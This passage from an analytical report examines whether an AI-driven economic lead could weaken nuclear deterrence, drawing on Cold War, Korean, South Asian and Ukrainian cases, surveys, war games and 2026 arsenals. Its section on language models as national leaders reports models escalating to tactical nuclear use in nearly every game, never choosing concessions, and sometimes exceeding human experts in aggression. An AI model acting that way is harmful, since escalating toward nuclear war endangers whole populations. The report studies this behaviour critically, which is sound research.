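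The Soviet Union mostly did not increase its military spending in response to Reagan, which is another problem for the popular account. Arms Control Wonk (2004), a blog, quotes the journalist Frances FitzGerald's finding that the American military budget was growing by an average of 8 percent a year while the Soviet Union "did not attempt to keep up". Soviet spending grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1985 to 1987 as a result of earlier decisions, and purchases of offensive strategic weapons grew by only 1.4 percent. FitzGerald writes that Gorbachev started cutting the budget in 1988. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reports an American intelligence estimate that spending still grew by about 3 percent that year, twice as fast as the economy. At those rates, military spending would take about nine years to rise from 14 to 16 percent of the economy.

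In July 1985, the Soviet government approved two large research programmes to match the American missile defence programme, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on documents from the Soviet defence bureaucracy. Many of the projects already existed, and the government made no commitment to deploy any of them. By 1987 it had lost interest in matching the United States and turned to countermeasures. One was a missile with up to ten second stages, which would give the defence many targets instead of one while the engines were still burning. Most of the countermeasures used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. The Soviet Union never had to deploy them because the United States never built the missile defence system.

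Reagan's programme was a case in which the leading state started an expensive competition and the lagging state declined to match it. Podvig concludes that the programme complicated arms control and did not help end the Cold War.

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who interviewed Gorbachev, rejected even the weak version of the bankruptcy claim. *Cheap oil killed Soviet Union not Reagan* (2024), a blog post, quotes them and offers another explanation. The Soviet Union relied on oil exports to pay for imported grain, and oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s. In November 1991 the state's foreign trade bank told the leadership there was no money left. The oil price collapse explains the timing of the financial crisis better than the defence burden, which had been heavy for decades, but it doesn't explain why a country with so much farmland needed to import grain.

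Soviet leaders could see that they were falling behind, and this may have persuaded them to retreat even though the arms race had not bankrupted them. Trachtenberg (2014) takes up this question in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* and cites William Wohlforth, a political scientist who explains the end of the Cold War mainly in terms of power. But if the military burden did contribute to the decline, the United States was not the main reason for that burden. Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, doubted that outside threats explained the Soviet build-up and attributed it to the leadership's own priorities. A rival can outspend a state in this way only if that state insists on competing, and a lagging state that wanted only to keep its second-strike capability could refuse.

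Trade pressure achieved little either. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales. Noren reports that this cut Soviet grain imports by 6 million tons in the year to September 1980, but other countries sold more than Washington had expected and the Soviet Union drew on its stocks. American sanctions on a gas pipeline to Western Europe failed because the Europeans wanted the gas. CIA analysts were consistently sceptical of embargoes because other countries wouldn't join and the Soviet Union could adjust.

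If the leader produced most of the world's output, its rival would have fewer alternative suppliers, so an embargo might do much more harm. The Soviet case also shows how hard it is to contain technology. A 1986 agency paper estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in advanced integrated circuits, and might have been 18 or 19 years behind without Western equipment, much of it acquired illegally.

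### North Korea

The economic gap is widest on the Korean peninsula. Winter-Levy puts the combined output of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand times North Korea's. South Korea's economy alone is about 60 times the size of North Korea's.

The United States and South Korea want to prevent an invasion of the South and to disarm the North. North Korea has not invaded since the 1953 armistice. The United States came closest to disarming it in 1994, when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018 and in Hanoi in 2019, but they reached no agreement to disarm the North.

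North Korea also gained little from the talks. Acton and Panda describe more than twenty years of stop-start negotiations in which its nuclear programme brought limited concessions, such as energy aid, but no broader political settlement. Between 1995 and 2008, American food and energy aid came to about $1.3 billion, or less than one dollar for every $100,000 of American output. Most of it came before the first nuclear test, so the United States was mainly paying North Korea not to build weapons, or feeding it during a famine, rather than giving in to an established nuclear power.

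Under the brinkmanship model, North Korea could have extracted a far larger payment. If Americans would lose a year's output in a nuclear war, even a one-in-a-thousand risk would justify paying 0.1 percent of that output to avoid it, about a hundred times what North Korea received. The most likely explanation for the smaller payment is that Washington never believed Kim or his father would start a war for money.

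Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason nobody has overthrown North Korea's regime. In 1994, before the North had tested a nuclear weapon, the Clinton administration considered bombing the country's main reactor. It held back partly because North Korean artillery could bombard Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from the border. China, which fought for the North in the Korean War, is another obstacle. An arsenal that can reach American cities makes an attack much more dangerous, but the regime had survived for half a century without one.

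North Korea is also the best evidence that heavy military spending need not eventually cause a poor rival to collapse. US government estimates put its military spending at a fifth to a quarter of output, well above the CIA's figure for the Soviet Union. The regime has kept this up through a famine and decades of sanctions. Chinese trade and the regime's willingness to let its people go hungry helped it survive. A government that had to win elections might not last as long.

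### India and Pakistan

India's economy was five or six times the size of Pakistan's in the late 1990s and is now about ten times as large, so this rivalry comes closest to the tenfold case. India wants Pakistan to respect the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, and to stop supporting militants who attack Indian targets. Pakistan denies responsibility for these attacks.

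In early 1999, less than a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India lost about 500 soldiers and recaptured many of the positions, but it ordered its aircraft not to cross the line, even when this made attacks on the Pakistani positions harder. Pakistan withdrew its remaining forces in July under American pressure. Its nuclear arsenal may have encouraged it to start the operation, which would be consistent with Kapur's argument about weaker nuclear states, but did not enable it to keep the territory.

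In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India responded by bombing a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan carried out its own air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and returned the captured pilot two days later.

India went much further in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Kashmir. It struck nine sites, some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft, and the two countries exchanged drone and missile attacks. India then hit several air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire ended the fighting after four days. India had also suspended the treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus river system, and Pakistan's government warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an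 act of war.

India's strikes have become deeper and more numerous as its lead has grown. Powell's model would predict this if growth improved the leader's chances in a small war without making a large one safer. But over the same years India also acquired better missiles and drones, elected a more assertive government, and saw each crisis end without Pakistan using nuclear weapons. Three crises are too few to separate these causes.

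To deter a rapid Indian invasion, Pakistan tried to lower its nuclear threshold. In 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a short-range missile that it says can carry a nuclear warhead. India has not sent its army across the border since, but it has launched air and missile strikes, which the Nasr was poorly suited to deter. After three crises, India has taken no territory and has not stopped militant attacks. Nuclear weapons explain much of India's restraint, because India could otherwise have used its resources to threaten Pakistan with a long conventional war.

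### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

At market exchange rates, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and NATO's combined output is about 25 times Russia's. These figures overstate the military gap because Russia pays its soldiers and arms workers in roubles. After adjusting for local prices, the American economy is about four times the size of Russia's.

Western governments wanted Russia to leave Ukraine but were unwilling to risk fighting Russia themselves. In 2022 President Biden ruled out sending troops or enforcing a no-fly zone, and warned that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. The United States was slow to supply longer-range weapons, and did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. Acton and Panda think Russia's arsenal probably also contributed to Washington's reluctance to let Ukraine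 join NATO.

Within those limits, a rich coalition could clearly sustain a war against a nuclear power at very little cost to itself, as long as someone else did the fighting. In the first three years of the war, Western governments spent about 0.2 percent of their combined output a year on aid to Ukraine. Because their combined output was 25 times Russia's, this equalled about 5 percent of Russia's output, not far below the 6 or 7 percent that Russia spent on its own armed forces. Only about half of the aid was military.

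Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine give in. Acton and Panda wrote in July 2026 that Ukraine was still trying to recover the four regions Russia claimed to have annexed in 2022, although President Putin had threatened to defend them with nuclear weapons. In August 2024, Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region. Russia retook most of that territory by the following spring without using a nuclear weapon.

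Ukraine's 2024 invasion of Russia's Kursk region suggests that crossing a nuclear state's border does not always provoke a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons against this small invasion by a weaker neighbour, perhaps because its leaders did not think the state was in danger. They might have responded very differently to an American division in the same place.

Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and an economy about ten times the size of Ukraine's, yet it failed to impose its will on Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Ukraine cared more about the outcome and had wealthy backers. A future state with an AI-driven lead could face the same difficulty if it threatened a lagging state's neighbour, although there may be no coalition richer than the leading state to help the victim.

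### How the cases bear on the three answers

Korea and Ukraine best support Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that deterrence limits the value of a lead. Very rich states have not gotten North Korea to disarm or Russia to withdraw, and they have avoided attacking either country directly. But neither case shows what would happen if a leading state used its wealth fully. Western countries could have spent ten times as much on Ukraine without approaching wartime levels of taxation. Some of the apparent effect of deterrence may be a lack of interest.

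Goldstein and Salib's claim that deterrence protects too little has stronger support than its critics might expect. The Soviet Union lost its sphere of influence, and Acton and Panda note that Russia's arsenal did not prevent Ukraine from leaving Moscow's. Pakistan could not stop India from bombing its air bases. In each case the nuclear-armed state survived but lost things it valued. However, East Europeans and Ukrainians acted for their own reasons, so the leading state did not simply take what its rival lost. It would find it harder to draw away an ally that was loyal to its rival and content.

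None of these cases supports the view that a large enough lead defeats deterrence, but they hardly test it. The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest example, and the United States had neither the bombs nor the will to exploit it. Later, the United States tracked Soviet submarines closely for years without attempting a first strike. Even with an economy a thousand times the size of North Korea's, it has not found a safe way to disarm the country. American leaders may have refrained because a disarming strike was never reliable enough. If AI made one reliable, their past restraint would be weak evidence of what a president would do.

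### Leads that grew slowly

None of these leads grew nearly as fast as the one in the growth-equation example. India's economy has grown 2 to 3 percent a year faster than Pakistan's. South Korea's lead over North Korea has grown more quickly. In the early 1970s, the South had about twice the North's population and a similar income per person, so its economy was about twice as large. It took about 50 years of growing 7 percent a year faster than the North for the South's economy to become 60 times as large.

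The poorer states needed the time that these speeds gave them. Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, and the Soviet government did not settle on its countermeasures until July 1987. Podvig notes that it planned to build them into the next generation of missiles, which was due in the mid-1990s. The full response would have taken about 12 years. That would have been soon enough only because the American weapons were also far off. A Soviet commission had judged that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. If the leading state had been able to build its shield in five years, the same plan would have left the Soviet Union without a full response for about seven years.

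When a lead grows slowly, both sides also have time to learn what would provoke a nuclear response. India tested Pakistan's reactions over 26 years, and Western governments sent Ukraine one new type of weapon at a time. A leader whose advantage multiplied within months would have no such record to guide it, and its rival would have to decide what was worth a nuclear war before knowing how far behind it would fall.

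| Case | Output ratio | What the richer side wanted | What it got | How far nuclear weapons explain the result | How the gap changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Under 3 to 1 by 1949 | Free elections in Eastern Europe, no Soviet expansion, a West German state | The last two, for the most part | Partly: the bomb encouraged Soviet caution, but the Soviet army limited American demands | Narrowed within four years |
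| United States and Soviet Union, to 1991 | 1.7 to 1 (CIA), up to 7 to 1 (Soviet economists) | No war, an end to Soviet control of Eastern Europe | Both, and the Soviet collapse | Much of the absence of war, little of the collapse | Widened slowly from the 1970s |
| United States and South Korea against North Korea | About 1,000 to 1 | No invasion of the South, disarmament of the North | No invasion, a temporary freeze, no disarmament | Partly: artillery and China also protect the North | Widened over about 50 years |
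| India and Pakistan | 5 or 6 to 1 in 1999, about 10 to 1 in 2025 | Respect for the Line of Control, an end to militant attacks | The Kargil positions, but no end to the attacks | Much of India's restraint | Widened by 2 to 3 percent a year |
| NATO and Russia, since 2022 | About 25 to 1 (15 to 1 for the United States alone) | Russian withdrawal from Ukraine without a wider war | Ukraine's survival, but no full withdrawal by July 2026 | Most of NATO's refusal to fight, but Russian threats did not stop Ukraine | Little change |

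## War games and survey experiments on accepting nuclear risk

American leaders never tried to disarm the Soviet Union, and it is hard to tell from history whether morality, fear of retaliation or doubt about success held them back. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these factors and leave the rest alone. They have asked the public to judge nuclear strikes, and have put officials, students and AI models in charge of imaginary countries. No participant risks losing a real city, so the results are a better guide to what changes people's minds than to how often leaders would choose nuclear war.

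### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a nuclear taboo has helped prevent nuclear use since 1945. She points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons even against the Vietcong, who had none to retaliate with. A taboo is stronger than ordinary reluctance because people who hold one find the act too abhorrent to consider. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that changing the costs and benefits should not easily change their minds.

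A strong taboo against using nuclear weapons would protect the lagging state from a nuclear first strike, even one that AI had made likely to succeed. But it would also make the lagging state's threat to use nuclear weapons first to save an ally less credible.

Surveys have found little sign of a taboo against using nuclear weapons among the American public. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion. Support for nuclear use rose dramatically when nuclear weapons had an advantage over conventional ones in destroying an important target. Opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies.

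In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. They surveyed 620 Americans in July 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. Respondents read a mock news story in which Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. In the story, the United States could either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers or use a nuclear weapon on Iranian civilians.

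According to Sagan's summary, reported in the Harvard Crimson (2017), about 60 percent of respondents approved of the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost as many approved when it would kill two million. The higher toll meant 100 civilians killed for each American soldier saved, rather than five. A survey of this size could have missed a drop in support of several percentage points, but not a collapse.

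*When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) reviews later experiments and reports that the same pattern largely holds in Britain, France and Israel. Researchers have reduced support by reminding people of ethical norms or vividly describing the civilian victims, but they have found nothing close to an absolute prohibition.

Schwartz's own experiments, three in the United States and one in India, varied which country carried out a nuclear strike. Respondents approved of a strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own government. These results suggest that allied publics might restrain a leading state less than many policymakers expect. Those policymakers assume that a state's allies would strongly disapprove if it used nuclear weapons.

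In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. An AI-driven lead might weaken the leading state's motive to use nuclear weapons to save its soldiers, because a state that could fight with drones and robots would have fewer soldiers at risk. The lagging state would still have that motive and would be losing more soldiers than the leading state.

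Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In a real crisis, people would hear politicians and generals argue about the strike before making up their minds. The surveys still show that many people will at least consider nuclear use, which someone with a true taboo would not do.

### Opponents that can retaliate

Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither did any target in Schwartz's experiments, as Schwartz notes in Lawfare. In those experiments, public support for strikes by foreign countries ranged from 37 to 54 percent. These figures measure people's willingness to kill foreigners who cannot strike back with nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether people would put their own cities at risk.

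Support for using nuclear weapons appears to be lower when the target can retaliate. Schwartz describes a study by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco in which Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO. In another, by Lauren Sukin, majorities of Americans and South Koreans opposed using them first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats.

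Schwartz considers these studies easy tests of the norm against nuclear use, because fear of retaliation could produce the same answers. That makes them more relevant than the other studies to a dispute between a leading and a lagging state. They suggest that fear of retaliation restrains people who might not be restrained by morality, so public opinion would protect the lagging state mainly as long as its arsenal could survive an attack.

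Approving of a nuclear strike is also different from accepting nuclear risk. Someone may oppose firing a nuclear weapon and still support sending ships into a blockade, even if doing so carries a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz came closer to measuring acceptance of nuclear risk by asking Britons whether they would give in to a nuclear threat, but they varied the type of threat, not the countries' wealth.

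### American officials in Cold War games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 political-military games that the US government held between 1958 and 1972. Senior civilian and military leaders took part and afterwards discussed the reasons for their decisions. At least some of them found the games realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence official John McNaughton remarked on how realistic Schelling's games had been.

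Pauly examined the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019), players mentioned deterrence in 12 games, the lack of any military need in nine, and damage to their reputation in eight. They mentioned ethics in no more than three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one, so if these officials held a nuclear taboo, they rarely talked about it.

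Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. The designers of one game, DETEX, tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, but the players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks. Pauly classified their reasoning as ambiguous, while Ludvik thinks it could count as a lack of military need. Ludvik also notes that the published descriptions of the scenarios are very short. In some scenarios, using nuclear weapons may never have been a serious option.

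If officials hold back mainly because the enemy can retaliate, an AI that removed this danger would also remove their main reason for restraint. Their second reason, a lack of military need, might become stronger, since a state with ten times its rival's output could usually win with conventional weapons. The lagging state would have more military need for nuclear weapons as its conventional forces fell behind, but it would still face retaliation. Pauly's games can't show how its officials would weigh that need against the risk of retaliation, because the players came from the richer superpower.

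The officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Surveys of the public may therefore overstate how willing leaders would be to use nuclear weapons.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally powerful neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

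The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyberweapon that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the enemy had the same weapon against them. In the first scenario, teams with a cyberweapon were more likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, only teams with a cyberweapon used nuclear weapons.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
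|---|---|---|
| Has the cyberweapon, enemy does not | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have it | 38% | 11% |
| Enemy has it, team does not | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has it | 28% | 0% |

Overall, 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. If the four groups were equal in size, that would be about nine teams, and the probability that all nine had the cyberweapon by chance would be roughly one in 500. The exact percentages are much less certain.

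Many players on vulnerable teams said that their vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Schneider and her co-authors had expected that such teams might strike first out of fear. But some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or automated the launch. This gives some experimental support to the earlier concern that a lagging state might do the same.

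The players were also overconfident. The researchers described the cyberweapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, including warnings that nobody knew how long the effect would last, but players took their own weapon more seriously than the enemy's. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with sole access to the cyberweapon used it. More than 30 percent of teams without one still planned a similar attack.

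In the earlier example, a president's doubts about an AI's forecast made a strike much harder to justify. Schneider's players, however, tended to play down doubts about their own weapon, which weakens the argument that doubt about a disarming strike would be enough to stop a leading state. But many of them thought a cyberattack was covert and unlikely to provoke escalation, and nobody would think that about a missile attack on the rival's silos. The enemy had also already invaded, so these teams had much stronger reasons to act than a leading state that was simply growing faster.

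Schneider and her co-authors read the low rate of nuclear use as evidence that the nuclear taboo remains strong. One player called firing first "a Rubicon", and another wrote that colleagues had impeached them for pushing to use the arsenal. But the enemy in this game could retaliate, at least if its command system worked, so fear of retaliation could also explain the restraint. Most of the nuclear use came from teams that could disable the enemy's launches without facing the same threat, which fits fear better than a taboo.

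### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run many more games if language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and themselves. Each turn, each model predicted the other's action, announced an intention and then secretly chose from a list of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

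At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models had 30 options, including eight concessions, but none chose a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because a model chose it deliberately and twice because a rule that simulated accidents escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action.

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The scoring tracked territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. Threats against cities also had limited effect on territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models' prompts also encouraged escalation, and one stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

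Two of the scenarios described a rising state challenging a declining one. Claude, playing the declining power, argued that backing down would invite challenges around the world. Payne counts such reasoning as support for power-transition theories, but the model's prompt already stated that retreat would have this effect. Each country also had the same forces whichever one was rising, so the scenarios did not test a growth lead.

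GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 percent of its games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. A lagging state might face something like a deadline if it expected to lose its deterrent within a year, though its human leaders might not behave as GPT-5.2 did.

Models chose nuclear use far less often in a different test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models short scenarios and a few options to choose from. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

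Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. The results differ partly because each game contains many decisions. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 27 percent of games of average length. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the prompts and fighting an opponent over many turns.

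The models' answers also changed for reasons that should not matter. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, though this gap could partly reflect real differences in strategy.

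In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games between AI models provide evidence about models, not people. The models learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep most of their doubts private. A model trained on these statements may therefore be more aggressive than the officials who wrote them.

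The limited comparisons with people support the same conclusion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne's study had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers.

Some analysts use AI models to study wars between people. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had a single model control both sides of a conflict and produced hundreds of simulated outcomes. Such simulations may help planners find possibilities they had overlooked, but repeating them does not make them better evidence about human leaders. The models' tendencies matter more if governments use them as advisers, in which case officials would need to test the specific models they rely on.

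### An experiment that would vary the lead

None of these experiments varied the size of an economic lead. Schneider and her co-authors kept their two countries equally powerful because they worried about having too few teams, but they did ask players to guess how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans. In the first scenario, most answers suggested that unequal power would increase the incentive for a conventional attack. In both scenarios, at least 40 percent of players thought unequal power would have led them to use more cyber operations.

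A survey could test the question directly. Respondents would play the leader of the lagging state, and researchers would randomly tell them that the rival's economy was the same size as theirs, ten times as large or a hundred times as large. Researchers would also tell half the respondents that their state's nuclear arsenal would survive any attack, and the other half that it might not. Respondents would then state the highest risk of nuclear war they would run before giving in to each of three demands, which are to give up a province, abandon an ally and accept a bad trade deal.

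If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, respondents with a secure arsenal should accept about the same risk for the province no matter how rich the rival is. Goldstein and Salib would expect them to accept much less risk for the ally. Aschenbrenner expects the arsenal itself to become vulnerable, so the relevant comparison for his view is how much more respondents concede when the arsenal might not survive. The survey could not show whether AI would make the arsenal vulnerable.

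The researchers would have to describe the arsenals carefully, because respondents might otherwise assume that a richer country also has better weapons. The three economic ratios and two kinds of arsenal make six groups. Detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent in the share of respondents who stand firm at a given risk would require about 390 people per group, or roughly 2,300 in total. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* had a larger sample.

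A war game would be much harder to run on this scale. Researchers would need about 190 teams even to detect a change from 40 percent with equal economies to 60 percent with a tenfold lead, and Schneider and her co-authors took two years to run 115. Researchers could start with a survey, then use a smaller number of games with officials to see whether discussion among advisers changes the answers. Some of those games should have the lead develop within a year, because none of the officials would have lived through a shift in power that fast.

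## How nuclear-armed governments are responding

How governments manage their nuclear arsenals is some evidence of whether they expect their deterrents to survive a richer or more capable rival. Unlike players in a war game, who lose nothing if they misjudge a threat, governments spend real money on these weapons. They also know secrets about submarines and sensors that outside researchers don't. China has expanded its arsenal since 2019, when it had about 200 warheads, though it could have stopped there if Waltz was right that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

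### Arsenals in 2026

China has kept expanding its nuclear arsenal. American assessments that Acton and Panda cite put its stockpile in the low 600s by 2024 and project more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the newest independent estimates, which are about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later.

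| State | Warheads available for use | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,700 | About 1,800 | Little change in 2025 |
| Russia | About 4,400 | Similar to the United States | Higher estimate, partly from new information |
| China | About 620 | Up to 34 | Roughly tripled since 2019 |

China added about 80 warheads a year between 2019 and 2024, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added only 20 in 2025. The slowdown may not be real, because they have to infer the number of warheads largely from missile deployments and estimated plutonium production. China would have to add about 76 a year from January 2026 to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

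China's launchers have multiplied faster than its warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. According to the Pentagon, it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It has also given its submarines longer-range missiles and is developing an early-warning system, which would let it fire the silo missiles before an incoming attack lands. Kristensen and Korda think China is putting some warheads on missiles and developing early warning to strengthen its second strike.

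But about 95 percent of China's warheads are still in storage, away from their missiles. A government that feared a surprise attack this year would probably not leave them there. China seems to be preparing for a threat it expects to grow, and to trust that it would have some warning of an attack today.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The American total of 1,800 is higher mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and excluded shorter-range weapons.

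President Putin offered to keep observing the limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. President Trump rejected the offer, and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In July, Acton and Panda knew of no evidence that either country had exceeded the old limits, but they doubted that this restraint would last. Each government now has less information about the other's forces, which gives it a reason to prepare for the worst.

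Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won", but they set no limits on weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. On the same day, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. He called this hard to do, but added, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth." This is close to Waltz's view that a small arsenal is enough to deter. Trump's government, however, is planning for a far larger one.

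The poorer states have been keener on limits. In May 2026, Xi and Putin endorsed freezing the ceilings at New START levels, according to an analysis by OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Equal limits most benefit the state that would lose an unrestricted competition, so Russia's position suggests some concern about being outbuilt. China would give up almost nothing by supporting a freeze, because its arsenal is far below the old ceiling. A freeze would also stop the United States from deploying more warheads to target China's new silos.

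### Answers to Golden Dome

In a joint statement in May 2025, Xi and Putin called the Golden Dome missile defence plan "deeply destabilizing", less than four months after Trump ordered it and before the United States had put any interceptors in orbit. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, compares this with their 2019 statement, which dealt with American missile defence only briefly. The 2025 statement describes how the United States could destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces with conventional or nuclear weapons and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

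In the earlier cost estimates, missile defence looked most affordable when combined with a successful first strike, which cut every cost-exchange ratio tenfold. Xi and Putin objected to this combination and to weapons that could disable missiles before launch. They therefore seem to fear several American programmes working together more than the shield alone, which they could probably overwhelm with their present forces.

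Russia and China repeated their criticism of Golden Dome in May 2026 and called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Public complaints are weak evidence that they fear the system, because complaining also helps them blame the United States for the arms race. Putin also boasted in 2018, when he presented new nuclear weapons, that no missile defence could stop them.

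Russia designed those weapons to get past earlier American defences, and they would not all work equally well against Golden Dome. In October 2025, Russia claimed to have flown the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. It flies too low for interceptors in space to hit, but aircraft and ground-based defences would have hours to find it. The Avangard is a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed, which makes it hard to intercept late in flight. But an ordinary ballistic missile carries it into space, so an interceptor in orbit could attack it during the boost phase.

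These programmes have moved slowly. Kristensen and Korda think the Burevestnik is still several years from deployment, after repeated catastrophic failures. The Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. They attribute Russia's problems to sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demands of the war in Ukraine.

China's nuclear build-up began well before Golden Dome, so the shield cannot be its original cause. Beijing says little about why its arsenal is growing. Golden Dome gives Beijing a further reason to continue. Acton and Panda expect both China and Russia to build more weapons long before the shield could stop many of their missiles.

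### American doctrine and American factories

The United States has not yet decided whether to expand its deployed nuclear force. The Pentagon is reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons, and its head of policy, Elbridge Colby, previewed the results in August 2026. He said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that this came close to acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China, which American governments have traditionally refused to do.

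NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. Colby instead wants more limited nuclear options, with shorter-range and less powerful weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) quotes him as saying that American interests in regional crises can be "non-existential" and that the force should reflect that. His reasoning resembles Schelling's about threats over limited stakes.

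If the report is accurate, China's missile build-up may already have made damage limitation so demanding that some American officials seem ready to give it less priority, even though China's economy is smaller than America's. But the Pentagon has not announced the change, Golden Dome continues, and supporters of nuclear superiority in Congress object. They argue that threats to use small nuclear weapons are believable only if the United States would also come out ahead in a larger nuclear war. Acton and Panda doubt that new limited options would help, because allies and adversaries question the president's willingness to use such weapons, and the United States already has about 425 deployed warheads with lower-yield settings.

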